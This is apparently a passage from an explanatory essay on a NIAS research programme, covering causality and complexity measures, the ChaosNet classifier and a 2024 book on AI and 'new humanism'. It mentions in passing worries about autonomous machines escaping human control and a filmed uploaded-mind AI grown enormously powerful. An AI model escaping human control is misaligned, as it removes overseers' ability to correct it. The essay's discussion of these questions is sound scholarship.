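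Later papers explored where the measure can be used, though none of them is about consciousness. Kathpalia and Nagaraj (2021), in *Time-Reversibility, Causality and Compression-Complexity*, ran it on time-reversed signals and concluded that it doesn't depend on the assumption that causes come before effects. Kathpalia, Manshour and Paluš (2022), in *Compression complexity with ordinal patterns for robust causal inference*, extended it to systems with several dimensions, which the original couldn't handle. *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024) uses a related compression measure in a decision tree, a standard machine-learning method.

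### Network Causal Activity

The group presented Network Causal Activity, its measure of consciousness based on causal influence between brain regions, at an IEEE engineering conference in 2019. It had tested the measure on electrical recordings from the brain surface of awake and anaesthetised monkeys. The National Institute of Advanced Studies describes the test without giving figures and suggests the measure could help neurosurgeons assess patients who can't report their experience.

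Monkey recordings suit this kind of test because anaesthesia is reversible, so researchers can compare the same animal awake and anaesthetised. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) proposes a different measure and uses public recordings from four monkeys. A grid of 128 electrodes on each monkey's brain took a thousand readings a second while the animal was awake, under anaesthesia and recovering.

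Telling a waking animal from an anaesthetised one is a fairly easy test, and a measure meant for the clinic needs to pass harder ones. *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* lists several measures that researchers had already tried on waking and anaesthetised brains, including Granger causality. The main competitor is the perturbational complexity index, for which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. According to the review *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, this index can separate conscious from unconscious states in individual people, across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. The review also describes a 2021 study of macaques by Afrasiabi and colleagues, in which an estimate of integrated information was the only measure that tracked small changes when they stimulated the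 thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

Anaesthesia is also an imperfect standard, because an unresponsive animal may still be having experiences. People often report vivid dreams after ketamine, but a monkey can't report whether it was dreaming. *Ketamine-Medetomidine General Anesthesia Occurs With Alternation of Cortical Electrophysiological Activity* (2022) found that the complexity of brain activity under that drug combination alternated between high and low instead of just falling.

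In a separate project on yoga and meditation, the group set out to study measures of consciousness along with synchrony between the brain and the cardiovascular system. The institute reports as the outcome that the group chose Network Causal Activity after evaluating many complexity measures. Other research suggests that meditators would be hard to rank on a single scale. The review *Meditation and complexity* found that brain activity tends to be more complex during meditation than at rest, but that regular practice lowers its complexity the rest of the time. Few people would take this decrease to mean that years of practice make people less conscious.

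### ChaosNet

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but a tiny change in its starting point soon leads to very different behaviour. Brain activity shows signs of chaos, down to individual neurons. Balakrishnan, Kathpalia and colleagues (2019), in *ChaosNet*, built a classifier whose artificial neurons are each a chaotic equation. (Balakrishnan is Harikrishnan, under another form of his name.) One of the two equations they used is the skew tent map:

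T(x) = x/b if x is less than b, and (1 − x)/(1 − b) otherwise

The classifier works as follows:

1. Scale every number in the input to lie between 0 and 1, and give each number its own neuron.
2. Start each neuron at the same value, q, and apply T again and again.
3. Stop a neuron when its value comes within a small distance of its input number. The number of steps is its firing time.
4. Record the fraction of those steps that the neuron spent above the threshold b. This fraction is the neuron's feature.
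5. To train, average the features of all the examples in each class, which gives one list of averages per class.
6. To classify a new item, compute its features and choose the class whose list points in the most similar direction (the highest cosine similarity).

In the paper's example, q is 0.23, b is 0.56 and the allowed distance is 0.01. For an input of 0.9, the neuron's value goes from 0.23 to 0.41, 0.73, 0.61 and then 0.896, where it stops after four steps. Two of the four values before the last are above 0.56, so the feature is 0.5.

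The method is less like a brain than its name suggests. Once q, b and the distance are fixed, a given input number always produces the same feature, and the neurons in the basic version don't affect one another. Training amounts to taking averages. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version with a second layer, which slightly improved accuracy on one dataset with at least four training examples per class.

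They reported accuracies of 73.89% to 98.33% with seven or fewer training examples per class, which they said was less than 0.05% of the data. That percentage is right for only one of their four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Share of data at 7 examples per class | Compared with other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | about 0.1% | Slightly ahead of a small neural network up to 8 examples per class, then behind it |
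| KDDCup'99 | Identify network attacks | about 0.01% | Ahead, except at 5 examples per class |
| Iris | Identify species of iris | 14% | Ahead throughout |
| Exoplanets | Sort planets by habitability | about 0.6% | Second to a decision tree |

The top score probably came from the irises, because that test set had 120 examples and 118 correct answers would give 98.33%. The researchers also chose q and b separately for each dataset, and for the irises they set b to 0.9867556. If they used further labelled examples to find such precise settings, the method needed more data than the training counts include.

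Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that adding noise to the trained parameters hurt ChaosNet less than it hurt a small neural network. But that network was a weak baseline, since it classified only 67.5% of the irises correctly even with little noise. The benchmarks were small and familiar even in 2019, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Neurochaos learning since 2019

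Later versions of the wider method, neurochaos learning, added features and dropped some settings. *A Novel Chaos Theory Inspired Neuronal Architecture* (2019) described a forerunner that used only firing time. By the time of *When Noise meets Chaos* (2021), the method took four features from each neuron: firing time, firing rate, the energy of its path, and the entropy (unpredictability) of its pattern of highs and lows. These features can also go into other standard classifiers. The 2021 paper is about stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise improves performance. Its neurons do not learn by backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network by passing errors backwards through it. *Biologically inspired ChaosNet architecture for Hypothetical Protein Classification* (2023) applied ChaosNet to proteins.

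Henry and Nagaraj (2025), in *Hyperparameter-Free Neurochaos Learning Algorithm for Classification*, removed the need to choose settings such as q. Their AutochaosNet takes its chaotic sequence from the Champernowne constant, 0.123456789101112…, made by writing the whole numbers one after another. Every finite string of digits appears in it, so the sequence eventually comes as close as one likes to any input. An ordinary starting value can lead to a loop that never reaches the input. AutochaosNet matched or beat ChaosNet and took much less time, but this comparison doesn't show how it performs against the best alternatives.

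*Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026) combines the method with self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and then learns from its own labels. According to the paper, the method can now also predict continuous values, and its main advantages are that it needs little data and is simpler and easier to interpret than deep learning. None of these claims concerns conscious experience.

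### Could these measures be applied to a machine?

One could calculate these measures for artificial systems. Effort-To-Compress works on any string of symbols, and *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* mentions that researchers have explored related measures on the neural networks of simple artificial agents. Interpreting the results would be difficult.

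Researchers can check a brain measure of consciousness against what people say when they wake up about whether they were dreaming. They extend it to monkeys because monkey brains are similar to ours. They cannot calibrate it for software, because there is no case where everyone agrees on whether the software is conscious. It is also unclear what to record. A language model's internal activations and the voltages in the chips running it are both candidates, and they could give quite different scores.

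Systems without minds can also easily score high. A random string is hard to compress, so it scores high on Effort-To-Compress. In their simulations, Kathpalia and Nagaraj found clear causal influence between two linked tent maps, which are similar to the equation that serves as a neuron in ChaosNet. A measure that simply added up such influences would give a pair of equations a score above zero.

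Even in brains, the complexity of activity doesn't always match the complexity of its causes. *Consciousness and complexity* uses the example of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that may not be necessary for consciousness. Its activity can look complex from outside, but according to the review, stimulating one small part would probably have little effect on the others. Conversely, when people close their eyes, their ongoing brain activity can become simpler while the response to a magnetic pulse stays as complex as before. Compression-Complexity Causality uses recordings without any stimulation, so it is open to this problem. Causes are easier to test in a computer, because engineers can change any part of a program and see what happens.

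ChaosNet is a poor candidate for consciousness on any of the main theories. Functionalists judge a system by what it does, and ChaosNet only compares lists of averages. For those who think biology matters, it has no cells or body, and each of its neurons is a single equation. Under integrated information theory, the basic version would have a Φ of zero because its neurons aren't connected to one another. Its chaotic behaviour isn't evidence of experience, since the weather is also chaotic.

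Balakrishnan and colleagues present ChaosNet as a brain-inspired classifier and do not suggest that it has experiences. The 2019 paper on Compression-Complexity Causality contains no data on consciousness. The institute proposes Network Causal Activity for use with patients. Nagaraj's comparison of the brain to a radio is part of a separate philosophical position, which these experiments were not designed to test.

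## The workshop, the talks and the 2024 book on minds and machines

Members of the programme dealt with AI more directly in a workshop, a few talks and an edited book. They asked whether a machine could think, have a goal or be conscious, and what people should value as machines take over more of their work.

### The workshop and the discussions

The organisers of the one-day workshop "Minds and machines: Debates on the nature of intelligence and experience" started from warnings by Nobel laureates, technologists and philosophers that AI might supersede humanity. According to the announcement, NIAS's *Minds and machines*, they wanted to ask what intelligence is and how people in computing, philosophy, psychology and the arts understand it. They also asked what makes something an agent, whether a machine can think and act as humans do, and how aesthetic and creative experience affects intelligence.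 The announcement is undated, but Nagaraj was one of the speakers, so the workshop took place no earlier than October 2015, when he joined.

Five of the nine speakers came from the programme: Menon, Nagaraj, Binoy, Rajaraman and Siddharth S. The others were Agerwala, a retired IBM scientist; the computer scientist L. M. Patnaik; Deepti Navaratna, who directed a regional arts centre; and Prathibha Karanth, whose organisation works with children who have communication disorders. Karanth's field is relevant to artificial minds because a child who can't speak is still conscious, so fluent language can't be necessary for consciousness. Chatbots raise the question of whether it is sufficient.

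The programme also held discussions under the name "Reading Glass". The October 2019 session combined integrated information theory, Kashmir Saivism and phenomenology. Integrated information theorists begin with features they think every experience has, then ask what a physical system must be like to have them. Phenomenologists describe those features, and the Kashmir Saiva philosopher Utpaladeva's claim that consciousness grasps itself may be one of them. But integrated information theorists count causal connections in hardware, and it's hard to say which connections would amount to a system grasping itself.

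Nagaraj's list of talks, *Published essays and other articles*, includes a session for students on consciousness, causality and AI in January 2020. On 26 August that year he and Harikrishnan led an online Reading Glass discussion called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Consciousness". The programme was therefore discussing the subject soon after the two had published ChaosNet, though the discussion's title doesn't show what view they took.

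On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nagaraj gave a lecture titled "Facets of Artificial Intelligence: from Turing to Sophia & Beyond" in a training programme that NIAS ran with the Department of Science and Technology. Sophia is a humanoid robot famous for its lifelike face and its interviews. When he lectured in the programme again in November 2023, his title was "The A.I. Revolution: from Turing to ChatGPT (& Beyond)". By then he had also helped run a half-day workshop on AI tools for research and writing.

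### What two film characters want

On 7 February 2020 Menon gave a talk at the Centre for Society and Policy on two science-fiction films. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a household robot called Andrew spends two centuries making himself more human. The world's legislature refuses to recognise him as human because he can't die, so he has his body altered to make it age. In *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster is a dying AI researcher whose wife uploads his mind to a computer. He becomes enormously powerful but accepts a virus that destroys him.

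Menon (2020) argues in *Andrew's Love and Will's Garden* that Andrew and Will both long for unconditional love and freedom. She calls these "transhuman", an unusual use of the word. Transhumanists generally want technology to free people from biological limits, above all death, whereas Andrew gives up immortality to get what he wants. In Menon's reading, both characters achieve something essentially human, though they die as a result.

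She also says that the films challenge simple ideas about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Psychologists test it in children by asking where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out of the room. A machine could pass that test without wanting anything, so Menon is right to look for something more. But the films are better evidence of what makes an audience accept a character as a person than of what machines could feel. They can't show that a machine could long for love, because the scriptwriters decided that Andrew does.

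The talk is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Menon's argument about the self. If longing requires someone who longs, then Andrew, who was made in a factory, must have acquired an experiencer. Her 2010 suggestion that the self emerges through interaction with nature and society would allow for that. Will raises a different problem because he began as a person. The machine might be Will or a copy that believes it is Will, and its longing can't show which, since the copy would feel it too.

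### The book and its "new humanism"

In *AI, Consciousness and The New Humanism*, Menon, Todariya and Agerwala (2024) ask whether a machine can "think, believe, aspire and be purposeful as a human", and what place hope and meaning have in a world of machines. Springer published the 349-page volume on 21 March 2024. The publisher's description lists nearly the same fields as the workshop announcement, in nearly the same order, so the book probably grew out of the workshop. By then Todariya was teaching at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. Agerwala, who had left IBM in 2014 after 35 years, was an adjunct professor at NIAS and at Pace University in New York.

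The book's exact contents are harder to establish. An early contents list for Menon and colleagues' volume has 25 titles, with two chapters numbered 22 and none numbered 14. Todariya's chapter is one of the two numbered 22, but IIIT Hyderabad's *Saurabh Todariya* lists it as chapter 16 of the published book. Three titles that came between his chapter and Ashwin Jayanti's on the early list no longer do in the published book. Several planned chapters were probably dropped, so a title on the early list shows only what the editors planned to include. That list includes Menon's film talk as "Bicentennial Saga of Consciousness".

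Only two of the 25 titles contain the word "consciousness". Others concern music, mental health, autonomous weapons and the humanities. One of the longest chapters in the published book, *Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in India and Ethical Aspects* (Sarkar, Singh and Varkey, 2024), isn't on the list. It takes 44 pages, about an eighth of the volume, to survey uses of AI from early diagnosis to end-of-life care. It argues that AI could help a country with too few trained health workers by relieving them of repetitive administrative tasks. The chapter is useful, but it has no bearing on whether the software has experiences.

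Humanism, broadly, is the view that human dignity and flourishing should be at the centre of ethics and culture. The phrase "new humanism" dates back at least to 1931, when the historian George Sarton used it for a culture that would unite science with the humanities. Menon, Gautama and Todariya used it in a 2021 chapter, "Post-COVID world and the New Humanism", for a government-published book about the pandemic. NIAS's *Saurabh Todariya* gives the chapter's subtitle as "intersections of wellness, philosophy and technology", so the group used the phrase in connection with health before applying it to AI. In the 2024 book it seems to mean asking what makes a human life worth living when machines can do more and more of what people do.

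The introduction to *Fundamental Reflections on Minds and Machines* (Menon, Todariya and Agerwala, 2024) cites just two works: a paper on why the idea of resilience doesn't appeal to social scientists, and *The Tacit Dimension* by the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face but can't explain how. Now that machines learn from examples instead of written rules, this is a much weaker reason to expect them to fail at such tasks.

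New humanism in this sense doesn't imply a view about machine consciousness. Someone could think human hope and meaning are precious whether or not they believe machines will ever have experiences. But if a machine did suffer, a humanist would have to decide whether ethics should still centre on humans.

### Thinking, causes and goals

The early list includes "Can Machines 'Think'? Machine intelligence and the phenomenal nature of thoughts". The subtitle refers to a debate about whether thinking has a feel of its own. When a Kannada speaker and a visitor who doesn't know the language hear the same Kannada announcement, their experiences differ, and some philosophers conclude that understanding is itself an experience. If all thought is an experience in this way, an unconscious machine can't think, even if it gives good answers.

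One objection to this argument is that the Kannada speaker's experience may differ only because the words call up images and feelings. Another is that human thoughts may not need experience, even if they often come with it, since people sometimes find the answer to a problem after they have stopped consciously working on it. Even if both objections fail, the argument, like Nagaraj's definition of understanding, can't be used against a particular machine unless one already knows that the machine is unconscious.

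"Can Machines Think Causally?", also on the list, is closer to the work of Nagaraj and Kathpalia on detecting causes in data. The classic reason for doubt is Pearl's distinction between seeing that something is so and making it so. A low barometer reading is a sign that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring one:

P(storm | barometer low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(barometer low)) = P(storm)

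The "do" in the second line means that someone has set the reading by hand. A system with only a record of readings and storms couldn't derive the second line from the first without some assumption about what causes what. This limits what a system can learn from correlations, but language models learn from text in which people describe experiments and explain causes, and AI agents can run their own experiments. Reasoning about causes also doesn't seem to require conscious experience.

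A more unusual title on the list asks whether machines can have a goal and looks for the answer in Bhoja, an eleventh-century theorist of Sanskrit literature. Its author may be Rajaraman, who explains Bhoja's theory in Indica Today's *The Place Of Kāma Among Other Puruṣārthas*. Bhoja wanted to know why some characters in literature achieve their goals and others don't. He matched four types of character with the four traditional goals of life, and held that harder goals require more of 24 good traits:

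| Character | Goal | Traits needed, out of 24 | Basis of the character's identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Uddhata* (haughty) | Wealth | 12–18 | Own traits |
| *Lalita* (graceful) | Pleasure | 18–24 | Own traits |
| *Udatta* (noble) | Ethical conduct | 24 | Ethical action |
| *Santa* (serene) | Liberation | 24 | Approaching withdrawal from action |

The traits include exalted birth and sex appeal. They also include learning, eloquence, skill and the ability to read other people's expressions, all of which a machine could have to some degree. But characters of Bhoja's first two types also identify with their traits. A character who succeeds through skill becomes surer of being skilful, which is pleasant, while failure weakens that identity and hurts. A chess program has a goal in the limited sense that it picks moves likely to lead to checkmate, but losing doesn't make it feel less skilful.

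Bhoja's metaphysics allows for artificial minds. He drew on Samkhya, which, like yoga, counts the intellect as unconscious matter, so engineers could in principle build one. The machine would lack a witnessing self that mistakes itself for that intellect, and in this tradition the goals of life belong to such a self.

### Embeddedness and artefacts

Todariya had already written about Heidegger and Kashmir Saivism in 2021. His chapter in the book, "The World as Affordances", begins with the effect of AI on traditional ideas about human intelligence and the mind's relation to the world, according to PhilPeople. An affordance is an action that a thing makes possible, such as sitting on a chair. The chapter's subtitle had "embodiment" in the early list but has "embeddedness in Heidegger" in the final version. The change matters because a robot has a body but may not be embedded in Heidegger's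 sense. Heidegger's carpenter picks up a hammer to drive a nail, to build a house for someone to live in, without first seeing an object of a certain weight and working out what it is for.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this idea from the 1960s onwards to criticise AI programs that relied on explicit facts and rules. He argued that such a program could never identify which of its facts mattered in a given situation, and he was largely right. Language models have weakened the argument, since they usually pick out what matters in a conversation without a body or a list of rules. A follower of Heidegger can reply that this ability comes from the writing of people to whom things matter, and that nothing matters to the models themselves. That may be true, but it needs its own defence, because if mattering requires experience, the reply assumes that the models have none.

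In *Investigating the Ontology of AI vis-à-vis Technical Artefacts*, Jayanti (2024) starts from a political problem. People who defend AI often say that it is just another technology, so its dangers are either familiar or exaggerated. Jayanti thinks philosophers have left this claim largely unexamined. Some argue about whether AI is really intelligent and others worry about autonomous machines escaping human control, but neither debate deals with what happens when companies put AI into everything. Jayanti therefore asks whether AI systems are the same kind of thing as ordinary artefacts, and applies two kinds of theory about what gives an artefact its function.

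Intentionalist theories hold that a corkscrew is for opening bottles because its makers or users intend it for that. Non-intentionalist theories base a thing's function on other facts, such as what it does in a larger system or which of its effects explain why people keep making copies of it. Language models are awkward for intentionalists who appeal to designers, because developers train a model to predict text and then to be helpful, but users find purposes for it that nobody planned. Intentionalists who appeal to users can account for these purposes more easily, but they would have to say that the model gets a new function with nearly every conversation.

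Jayanti thinks that clarifying what AI is will be crucial to understanding its moral significance. This seems right for questions about responsibility, where it matters whether a harmful result was part of the design. It is less clear for the harms themselves, since a biased hiring system does the same damage to applicants whatever philosophers decide its function is.

### Values from outside Silicon Valley

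The chapter on Advaita ethics treats happiness as the result of living ethically, in harmony with society and nature. Artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology offer new ways to be happy, but together with market competition and democratic aspirations they also create new dilemmas. The chapter proposes a global conversation about these dilemmas, to which Advaita could contribute a worldview and a system of values.

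Modern Advaitins often argue that hurting another person means hurting oneself, since everyone is ultimately the same self. Paul Hacker, a historian of Indian philosophy, argued that this idea owes more to Schopenhauer than to Sankara. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because if separate people are only an appearance, one could equally conclude that the harm is too. And one can't use it to decide how to treat an AI system without first deciding whether the one self manifests in that system.

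"Singularity Beyond Silicon Valley", another title on the early list, is probably by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who has been a visiting researcher at NIAS. In *Global Values and Virtuous AI*, Geraci argues that the way people talk about a technology affects what they do with it. He says much talk about AI is religious in form, predicting that people will build godlike machines and join them by uploading their minds. He doesn't think this makes the predictions false, but he points out that Japanese roboticists rarely share them, so organising AI research around superintelligence isn't inevitable.

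Geraci offers four ideas from Korea and India as alternatives:

- *Jeong* is a deep bond that people build up through good and bad experiences together. An AI designed around it would strengthen relationships in which both sides give something, unlike social media built for advertising.
- *Hwarangdo* was an ancient Korean youth organisation whose members fought but also danced, sang and swore never to kill without just cause. Geraci takes it as a model for military AI that values life.
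- *Swaraj*, or self-rule, was a goal of India's independence movement. Gandhi cared even more about individual self-rule than about national self-rule, and Geraci wants AI that works for its users, for instance by finding fake news and revenge porn.
- *Swadeshi*, or self-sufficiency, was the Indian response to cheap British goods. Geraci thinks it could guide decisions about AI and jobs.

In *The Virtuous Well*, Geraci (2025) develops this project further and also draws on Won Buddhism, a modern Korean movement. The proposals are attractive but leave difficult problems unsolved. Self-rule for a nation can conflict with self-rule for its citizens, as when a government wants control over what a chatbot may say. Geraci also calls worries about AI safety "usually overblown" and suggests that getting the ethics right would probably make AI safe. This overlooks the possibility that developers may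 agree on excellent values and still fail, for technical reasons, to build a system that acts on them.

Geraci also imagines an AI that might "feel" a connection to people, and he puts the word in quotation marks. An AI could be designed to behave as if it felt *jeong* whether or not it felt anything. Most of his proposals would work equally well in either case, so they don't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

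### Agerwala's forecast

Agerwala's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is about systems that use statistical learning and limited inference for particular purposes, such as internet-connected devices, conversational AI and semi-autonomous vehicles. Agerwala thinks these systems can do a great deal of good but also cause harm that nobody anticipated. As a remedy he proposes "Ethical Design", in which widely accepted moral standards would guide people at every stage from first idea to deployment, and engineers would work with economists, linguists, anthropologists and others, depending on the problem. PhilArchive, a database of philosophy papers, recorded no citations of the chapter, although its records would not reflect readers in engineering and policy.

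In the chapter, he also predicts that most AI will stay narrow for years to come and that general AI "will not develop anytime soon". Less than three years later, this looks wrong or close to it. Conversational AI, one of his three examples of narrow technology, has become the most general software there is. The same models write programs, do mathematics and answer medical questions.

Whether general AI has arrived depends on the definition. Geraci notes that the term can mean a system able to do a wide variety of tasks, as a human can, but that people generally use it for one that surpasses human intellect. Today's models largely meet the first definition, at least for work on a computer, but whether they meet the second is still open to dispute.

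Agerwala's argument for ethical design holds even though his forecast was wrong, but such design is now harder to carry out. He recommends choosing experts by problem domain. A team designing a car's braking system can do this because it can list the situations the brakes must handle. Developers of a general model can't, because they don't know whether the next user will want a poem, a diagnosis or malware.
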